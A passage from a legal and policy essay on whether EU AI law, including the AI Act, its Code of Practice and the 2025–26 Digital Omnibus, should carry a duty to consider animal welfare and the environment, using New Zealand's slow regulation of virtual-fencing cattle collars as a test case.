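- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

"Non-human welfare" belongs to the first route. The appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, name it among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" when compiling their own list. Other examples include the environment, public mental health, privacy and concentration of power. A signatory therefore has to consider animals, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to them.

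That conclusion would usually be easy to reach. For example, a model might advise poultry companies across Europe and regularly recommend putting as many birds in each barn as the law allows. The risk would be systemic only if it were specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, had a significant impact on the EU market, and could spread at scale. Advice that thousands of farms follow might meet the second and third conditions, but it would probably fail the first, because an older model or a human consultant could recommend the same thing.

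Someone who wanted a wider reading could rely on the Code's rule for doubtful cases, under which signatories are to interpret the appendix in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. Harm to the billions of animals on farms could be severe. But the rule also refers to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". Animals could be covered only under the last of these, on the argument that their suffering is society's concern.

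If a risk to animals did pass the test, the company would have to do much more than Article 13 requires. It would have to work out how the harm might happen, estimate it, decide whether it was acceptable, and reduce it if it was not. The Code combines a weak duty to consider many values with a strong duty to control the few risks that pass the test.

Outsiders will struggle to see how companies use the first route, because signatories report to the AI Office and may tell the public much less. The frameworks companies published in 2025 resembled the fixed list. OpenAI's, from April, tracked biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's, from September, also covered harmful manipulation. Neither had a category for animals. This is weak evidence that the companies ignored them, since OpenAI's framework predates the Code and a company need not create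 a category for every risk it has considered and rejected. The Code's drafters also expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so even if all of them considered animals, most of the AI used on farms would not be covered.

### An amendment without an impact assessment

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains that the Commission wrote no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and thought there were no policy options that it could meaningfully compare. It published a staff working document instead. Six days after the proposal, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three earlier sets of proposals.

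*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that some stakeholders did not consider the changes merely technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* argues that the package made substantive changes without properly assessing their effects.

The negotiations supported the critics. The Commission wanted the start date of the rules on high-risk systems to depend on when technical standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, as an industry association had suggested. The Commission also wanted to end the registration of systems in sensitive fields whose makers had judged them not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept the registration but shortened the form. An impact assessment could have compared these options. The Parliament and the Council also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real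 people without their consent, so they did not limit themselves to technical corrections.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which lawmakers signed on 8 July, barely changed the wording of the AI Act's environmental provisions. It did not change the Act's aims, the energy records, the definition of a serious incident, the list of topics for voluntary codes or the 2028 review. It added a separate request for standards that would help companies comply with several laws at once. Organisations that assess fundamental rights may now reuse parts of their data protection assessments, which could save work but is unlikely to add environmental effects to what they assess.

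The delay matters more, because the rules that define high-risk systems and the duty to assess fundamental rights will now apply only from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Until then, the duty to report environmental harm from high-risk systems will probably have little effect, because it depends on a classification that does not yet apply.

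The amendment also lets the Commission relax requirements for some products if other EU laws protect "health, safety or fundamental rights" equally well. The environment is not on that list, so whether the Commission must check for environmental protection depends again on whether it counts as part of fundamental rights. The amendment is based on Article 114, so Articles 11 and 13 applied again, but none of its 47 recitals, where lawmakers give their reasons, mentions environmental protection or animals.

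### UNESCO's recommendation and Britain's abandoned duty

The widest list of values is in a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which has no legal force. The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. It calls on governments and companies to assess and reduce the environmental impact of AI over its whole life, including the carbon footprint and the mining of raw materials. The AI Act's energy records cover much less, but the AI Office can demand to see them, while UNESCO can only ask governments to report every four years. The recommendation's preamble mentions animal welfare as something AI may affect, but the text doesn't spell out any protection. Serbia's ethical guidelines of 2023 go a little further, stating that AI systems must be in harmony with the well-being of animals, people and the environment, but they aren't binding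 either.

Britain came close to creating a true duty to consider for AI. In a white paper of March 2023, the Conservative government set out five principles for the regulators that already oversee fields such as medicine, finance and competition:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress

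Regulators would apply the principles voluntarily at first. The government expected to introduce a legal duty to have "due regard" to them later, when Parliament had time. The public sector equality duty uses the same phrase, and the South Wales facial recognition case had shown that British judges can enforce it. Under such a duty, a regulator that had never considered whether a medical AI system was fair might have lost in court.

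The duty would not have directly helped the environment or animals, because a duty to consider helps only the values written into it. None of the principles mentions either, and the white paper expressly left the sustainability of AI outside the framework.

The government never introduced the duty. In February 2024 it decided to keep the principles voluntary for the time being and asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. It lost the general election that July to the Labour Party, whose manifesto instead promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

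## Would a new duty to consider animals or the environment change AI law?

A new clause in the AI Act requiring officials to consider animals would probably change very little, because Article 13 TFEU already requires EU lawmakers to do so when they regulate the internal market. It could change more if it came with published evidence and a minimum standard. New Zealand is a useful test case because farmers there have used software to steer cattle since 2020, while officials debated safeguards.

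### A proposal to amend the AI Act

A proposal published in July 2025 would rewrite parts of the AI Act to protect "sentient nonhumans", meaning animals and any AI systems that turn out to be able to suffer. Its suggested legal basis is Article 13. The table groups the main amendments by the duties they would impose.

| Part of the AI Act | Proposed change | Kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1, on the Act's aims | Add the protection of sentient nonhumans | Consider |
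| Article 9, on risk management | Include risks to their well-being | Consider, then reduce |
| Annex IV, on technical documentation | Describe effects on them and steps to prevent harm | Record |
| Article 3, on serious incidents | Count significant harm to them | Report |
| Articles 64–69, on governance | Put experts on animals and artificial sentience on the advisory bodies | Seek advice |
| Articles 6–7, on high-risk systems | Add systems that significantly affect them | Firm rule |
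| Article 5, on banned practices | Ban systems that worsen animals' well-being or cause unnecessary suffering | Firm rule |

The duties to consider depend on firm rules about which systems they cover. Article 9 and Annex IV apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out livestock management. If lawmakers widened the risk assessment to include animals without adding a farm category, the maker of a recruitment tool would have to consider animals, but the maker of software for crowded chicken barns would not.

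The proposed bans, by contrast, cover too much. They would outlaw AI that worsens the well-being of animals kept for food, work, experiments or entertainment. But a single product might help a farmer fit more hens into a barn and also spot sick hens sooner. To judge whether it worsens the hens' well-being, an inspector would need a baseline, which the proposal does not specify.

Proposals on the environment divide in the same way. The Parliament's 2023 text would have required some organisations to assess environmental harm, which is a duty to consider. It would also have required developers of the largest models to apply standards on energy and waste, which is closer to a firm rule. As a smaller step, lawmakers could amend the Act to require makers of general-purpose models to publish the energy figures they already have to record. The Commission's 2028 review will be an obvious time to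 propose this or to make the energy standards binding.

### How far Article 13 can carry it

Article 13 gives the EU a reason to amend the AI Act, but the power to do so must come from another legal basis. For farm animals, the Act's main legal basis can supply that power, because it lets the EU remove obstacles to trade, and differing national rules on a farm device are such an obstacle. The EU has already adopted detailed animal protection as internal market law, in its ban on animal-tested cosmetics.

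The proposal also cites two articles of the AI Act as requiring consistency with the treaties, but they add little to its argument. Article 5(8) leaves prohibitions in other EU laws in force, and Article 96 calls for Commission guidelines on how the Act relates to those laws.

Extending the duty to AI systems needs a separate argument. Article 13 protects animals because they are sentient. That reason could arguably apply to anything that can suffer, but the treaty's duty covers only animals. Lawmakers would need grounds to think that some AI systems can suffer, and a test that regulators could apply. Researchers do not agree on how to detect sentience in nonhumans, as noted in the proposal.

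*Artificial Intelligence Tools in Animal Protection* (Lénárdné Maletics, 2026) compares two cases. In 2015 a court in Buenos Aires recognised an orangutan called Sandra as a non-human person with rights to life, liberty and better living conditions. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, at an investment event. The judge in Sandra's case reasoned that people must respect animals because animals are sentient. Sophia's citizenship did not depend on whether the robot could feel anything, so it is no precedent for protecting AI systems on the grounds in Article 13.

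### Steering cattle by sound and electric pulse

In virtual fencing, each cow wears a collar with a GPS receiver, and the farmer draws a boundary on a phone. The collar makes a sound when the cow approaches the line and gives her an electric pulse if she keeps going. The farmer can move the herd to fresh grass by redrawing the line, without entering the field.

The collars play a sound before they give an electric pulse, and the method relies on cows learning to turn back when they hear it. Caroline Lee of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, told a meeting of vets that the pulse is painful, according to a summary from the New Zealand Veterinary Association (NZVA, 2025). The welfare case for the collars therefore depends on cows learning quickly and seldom feeling the pulse.

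The largest supplier in the New Zealand debate is Halter, a local company. It had almost 200,000 cows in the country by May 2024, according to Hellstrom's *Submission on the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals Amendment (Virtual Stock Fencing)* (2024). Hellstrom once chaired the government's National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee and now works with Halter as an animal welfare advocate.

Welfare bodies disagree about the collars. Britain's official Animal Welfare Committee found benefits for nutrition, health and welfare, provided that suppliers build in safeguards and farmers use the system properly, according to Dairy Global's *Virtual fencing and cattle welfare explored*. The charity SPCA New Zealand, in *SPCA signs petition for a Parliamentary Inquiry into virtual fencing technology* (2024), opposed training that punishes animals and asked for more research before farmers used the collars.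 It calls the existing research "currently ambiguous" and accepts that some alternatives, such as moving cattle with dogs, may be worse, but it worries about cows that never learn the system, collars that malfunction, and boundaries that cut animals off from water or shade.

Tim Rhodes, who milks 125 cows, objects to how virtual fencing moves a herd as well as to its electric pulse. He told RNZ (*Golden Bay farmer opposes virtual fencing*, 2023) that he found it horrible to watch a herd turn and leave a field in step, with no chance to sniff flowers or squabble in the lane.

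### Seven years of safeguards in draft

New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act has expressly recognised animals as sentient since 2015. Commercial use of virtual fencing collars began in 2020, and five years later there was still no specific regulation of virtual fencing or of electricity in such devices, according to McLeod and Beattie (2025), cited in *Code of Ethical Conduct Virtual Fencing Technology* (2026), a presentation by the veterinary charity VAWA. General rules did apply, and the law firm Gifford Devine notes that collars must not injure animals. It also notes that the ministry had received one complaint about virtual fencing and found no cause for concern. This is weak evidence that the collars are safe, because cows cannot complain and, as the VAWA presentation warns, non-disclosure agreements can stop farmers from sharing problems.

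The advisory committee had proposed safeguards in 2022, when it consulted on a new welfare code for dairy cattle, according to the New Zealand Government's *Government Response to the Petitions Committee Report* (2025). A minimum standard would have required people to design, maintain and use any technology in a way that minimised the likelihood of distress, pain or injury. Farmers would have had to find another way to manage cows that did not adapt. The committee also recommended, as best practice, against using unpleasant or painful (aversive) techniques to train animals to new technologies.

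The committee put its strictest view in a recommendation, which farmers may ignore, whereas failure to meet a minimum standard can be evidence in a prosecution, according to Beef + Lamb New Zealand's *Consultation on updates to the code of welfare*. Taken literally, the recommendation would rule out the collars, which teach cows with electric pulses.

More than 3,000 submissions followed. In June 2024 the associate agriculture minister, Andrew Hoggard, wrote to the committee telling it to "consider practicality and economic impact" (Rural News Group, 2024). He returned the draft code for it to reconsider key areas. The committee had also been writing an opinion on farm technologies, including virtual fences and wearable devices. It paused that work because Hoggard had told it in the letter to put the codes first, according to the minutes in the National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee's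 *NAWAC General Meeting* (2025).

Rhodes's farm had meanwhile petitioned Parliament for an inquiry. After nearly a year, the committee handling the petition recommended that the new code include guidance on virtual fencing, especially near milking sheds. *AI and Animal Welfare*, a case study by the policy president of New Zealand's Animal Justice Party, quotes the government's July 2025 reply as calling virtual fencing "not a key area for reconsideration". The quotation makes the government seem more dismissive than it was, because the reply's next sentence called the review an opportunity to look at the standards on virtual fencing.

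The ministry issued the new code in September 2026, and it takes effect on 19 April 2027, about seven years after the collars came into commercial use. The New Zealand Government's *Practical changes in new Dairy Code of Welfare strengthen reputation* (2026) announced stricter rules on feeding calves and on how thin a milking cow may become. The minister also recommended regulations on tethering and the electrified gates that push cows towards the milking area. The announcement did not mention virtual fencing.

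Suppose the European Commission had to set the terms on which companies could sell such collars across the EU. Nobody has tried the following three designs of the duty on this technology, so the results are inferences from how similar duties have worked elsewhere.

### A bare clause

Under the simplest design, the AI Act would require officials to pay full regard to animal welfare when they apply it. The Commission would have to show that it had considered the cows' welfare. It could probably do this in a paragraph conceding that the pulse hurts, but adding that most cows learn to avoid it and that farmers save labour.

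A national government could challenge the decision directly, but a welfare group would normally have to go through a national court. Either would have to prove a manifest error, and because welfare bodies are divided, both would very likely lose. Companies would then sell the collars on the terms the Commission already preferred.

New Zealand's experience supports this prediction. Its Act recognised sentience and, unlike a bare clause, also contained general rules against causing pain, yet the collars reached farms without specific safeguards. A new clause could help a government defend a ban on the collars against a challenge that the ban is a barrier to trade, but Article 13 already gives it that argument.

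A duty confined to AI law could also be too narrow. The AI Act covers systems that infer from data how to produce their outputs. A virtual-fencing collar that learns each cow's habits would probably count, while one that follows a fixed rule, playing a sound at the boundary and giving an electric pulse beyond it, might not. The cow feels the same pulse from both, but the duty could protect her only from the collar that learns.

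### A clause with a published assessment and reasons

Under the second design, the Commission would have to publish an assessment before deciding and explain any decision to give animals less protection than the evidence supported. The 33 parliamentarians who wrote to the animal welfare commissioner in April 2026 asked for much the same under Article 13.

The assessment would need to cover how often cows receive a pulse, during training and afterwards, and how many never learn. Averages would not be enough, because they can hide the cows for which the system has failed. If 490 cows in a herd of 500 received one pulse a week and the other ten received 50, the average would be only about two per cow.

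The companies probably have these figures. In its *Answers to supplementary questions* (2024), Halter told a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales, Australia, that it uses data on cues and behaviour to run its safeguards. If a cow does not respond, the system switches off for her until she is moving freely. A regulator could ask how often this happens. The duty should make the regulator responsible for getting an answer, as the Court of Appeal held South Wales Police responsible for investigating bias in software whose supplier kept its training data secret.

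Anyone could point out that the assessment was missing or omitted the cows that never learn. The European Ombudsman could investigate. A government could argue before the Court of Justice that officials had lacked the relevant facts, but an animal welfare group would still struggle to sue.

The Commission would most likely allow the collars and add conditions that leading manufacturers already meet, such as the automatic switch-off. This would be a gain, because the conditions would also bind less careful competitors. But the procedure could also produce a good document without leading to a rule. New Zealand's committee wrote a literature review and draft standards in 2022, and the petition led to a parliamentary committee's report and a formal government reply. Neither process had to end in a decision about collars by a particular date.

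The published assessment could also favour the technology, as the British committee's did, so critics who expect a study to stop virtual fencing may be disappointed.

### A clause with an expert body, standing and a minimum standard

The third design adds an independent expert body, a right for welfare groups to go to court, and a minimum standard for collars. The Commission would have to ask the experts for an opinion, publish it, justify any departure from it, and refuse collars that failed the standard. It would also need a clear power to impose conditions. The American department that studied engineered alfalfa for years lacked that power and could not restrict the crop.

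New Zealand's draft standard is a reasonable starting point, but "minimises the likelihood of distress" would be hard to enforce. EU pig farmers have evaded a similarly open-ended rule on tail docking for decades. An inspector could more easily check a rule that requires the collar to stop after a fixed number of pulses, the farmer to then move the cow behind an ordinary fence, and the collar to record both.

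Giving welfare groups standing to sue is harder than the proposals suggest. The treaty sets out who may challenge EU legislation in the EU courts, and an ordinary law such as the AI Act cannot change that. Lawmakers could, however, let welfare groups ask the Commission to reconsider its own decisions, as environmental groups already can. A group can challenge a refusal in court because the refusal is addressed to it. The Act could also require national courts to hear welfare groups' complaints when an authority ignores a collar that breaks the standard.

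Under this design, collars would probably go on sale somewhat later, with a compulsory cut-off, published figures on pulses, and a way to remove cows that do not learn. Most of these changes would come from the minimum standard. The right to sue would matter mainly as a threat to authorities that did not enforce the standard.

Australia already comes close to this result without a general duty to consider. Several states used to prohibit electric collars on livestock, so companies had to present evidence to lawmakers to get permission. In *Virtual Fencing*, RSPCA NSW asked for mandatory codes of practice before any change in the law and a review 12 to 18 months after it. By January 2026, virtual fencing was legal in all six dairying states (Hancock 2026, *Virtual fencing and herding option now available to all dairy farmers*).

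Victoria's conditions require that collars fit without injuring the animal and that farmers can observe their cattle and correct problems, which seems to exclude herds that roam large areas unsupervised, according to Beef Central's *RSPCA promotes development of code of conduct for virtual fencing*. The New Zealand vet Helen Beattie told the same webinar that her country was "losing in this area". Nobody there needed permission, so critics had to argue for rules after farmers had bought the collars. Whether a technology's supporters or its critics must act first may matter more than how lawmakers word the duty.

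An expert body's independence depends on the rules that govern it. New Zealand's National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee produced the most careful safeguards in the debate, but a minister could send back its code and set its priorities. Its *Code of Welfare Evaluation Report* describes how a working group of dairy companies, farmers' organisations, vets and officials first revised the code, while the committee asked animal welfare organisations for written comments. An elected minister is entitled to ask what a rule will cost, but if the minister can also delay the expert opinion, the public may never learn what the experts would have advised.

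### Objections from farmers and from critics of symbolic law

Federated Farmers, New Zealand's main farming lobby, said the draft dairy code would make farms less viable and probably not improve animal welfare, according to Rural News Group. It wanted the code to specify outcomes and let farmers choose the methods. Its complaint was about the whole code, and the cost argument is weaker for collars that already collect the data and contain a cut-off. Small manufacturers would find the same paperwork harder than large ones, so lawmakers should ask for a few figures instead of a long report.

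Choosing whether to regulate outcomes or methods is harder. A rule that cows must not suffer avoidable distress lets farmers find the cheapest way to comply, but inspectors then have to argue about what distress looks like. A fixed limit on pulses is easy to check but may become outdated as collars improve. Regular reviews would help keep it current.

*AI and Animal Welfare* criticises a New Zealand bill that would have required the benefits of regulation to exceed its costs in economic terms, because relief from pain seldom has a price. A duty to consider animals would not remove that imbalance, but it could require officials to report the number of animals affected alongside the monetary costs and benefits.

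Who is harmed by slow rule-making depends on whether the technology can be used in the meantime. In New Zealand, farmers were already using the collars, so the delay mostly left cows without specific protection. Where the law bans collars until someone approves them, delay keeps farmers from using them and postpones the environmental benefits.

On New Zealand's hilly Banks Peninsula, the regional council is testing collars to keep cattle out of small, scattered wetlands that are hard to fence. Ian Lloyd, a farmer in the trial, said in Environment Canterbury's *From curious to convinced* (2026) that he could now protect places he would never have fenced. An environmental duty in AI law would therefore favour the collars, while a duty to animals would call for caution. If the law only required officials to consider both values, they could cite whichever one suited a decision they had already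 made.

A minimum standard handles such conflicts better, because it protects every cow to a certain level before officials weigh the wetland. In 2016 a parliamentary committee gave New Zealand's committee similar advice, telling it not to meet minimum standards by trading some of an animal's needs against others. Some conflict would remain. If ten cows' collars switched off, those cows could walk into the marsh until the farmer moved them.

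Measuring welfare is a more serious difficulty. A low number of electric pulses may mean that a cow has learned the boundary and grazes calmly, or that she has become afraid to walk about. The figures also would not show cows leaving a field in step, which Rhodes complained about. VAWA adds that sellers often credit steering with benefits that come from the collar's health monitoring. Halter said it had alerted farmers to more than 260,000 cows showing signs of illness in a year, but a collar without the pulse could do that too.

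A better study would compare cows wearing collars that only monitor, cows wearing collars that also steer, and cows behind ordinary electric fences. Rural News Group reports that the vets' association supports responsible use of the technology and wants more independent research on long-term effects. Until such studies exist, a published assessment should state what is unknown. That uncertainty is a reason to set a cautious limit now and revise it later, since waiting for a perfect measure would leave each manufacturer to choose its own limit.

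Critics also fear that lawmakers will cite a general clause instead of passing specific rules. New Zealand's experience gives this some support. In 2025 the government answered the petition by saying that the code review was the right place to deal with virtual fencing. That may have been true, but it also postponed the matter by more than a year. There is little evidence, however, that a clause makes later rules less likely, and supporters can reply that the EU legislated on dogs and cats with Article 13 in place. The risk seems greatest when lawmakers offer the clause as a compromise in place of a specific rule that was close to adoption.

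### Rights for animals and nature in existing EU law

Another approach would need no new clause. The legal scholars Yaffa Epstein and Eva Bernet Kempers argue in Verfassungsblog's *Rights for Non-Humans in EU Law* (2025) that EU animal welfare and environmental laws can already be read as giving rights to animals and nature, even though they do not mention such rights. Herlin-Karnell and Arvidsson (2025), in *Animal Rights*, explain that the argument draws on the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed a right as the counterpart of someone else's duty.

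EU law obliges farmers to ensure that their animals do not suffer unnecessary pain. If a farmer owes that duty to the cow, the cow has a right not to suffer such pain from a collar. But a judge could hold that the farmer owes the duty to the state or the public, just as a driver who must not damage a listed building does not owe that duty to the building. Epstein and Bernet Kempers can reply that a cow, unlike a building, has interests, and that the treaty recognises this by calling animals sentient.

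Even if a court agreed, the right would be no wider than the duty behind it. Article 13 would give the cow a right to full regard for her welfare, which the Commission could respect while approving the collar. The rule on unnecessary pain would give her more, but a court would still have to decide which pulses were necessary, and a fixed limit would make that easier to decide. Somebody would also have to sue for her. An animal rights organisation sued for Sandra the orangutan, who moved to a sanctuary in Florida in 2019 and lost her special legal status on leaving Argentina. That case concerned only where one animal would live, and a ruling about one dairy cow would also settle little for the rest of the herd unless regulators turned it into a general rule.

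Ester Herlin-Karnell would go further and put animals into the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This could have a large legal effect, since the Court of Justice relied on the Charter to strike down the exception for sex-based insurance premiums. But every member state would have to agree to the change, while the EU can adopt a rule on collars by majority.

The legal philosopher Hans Lindahl doubts that Charter rights would help much. In his contribution to *Animal Rights*, he argues that they could be largely symbolic if they distract from the property, contract and company laws that allow people to treat animals as goods. He proposes a charter of human obligations towards other forms of life, with duties that nobody can negotiate away. For a cow that has not learned to avoid the pulse, such a duty would be more like the compulsory cut-off than Article 13, because it would apply whatever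 the farmer saved by leaving the collar on.
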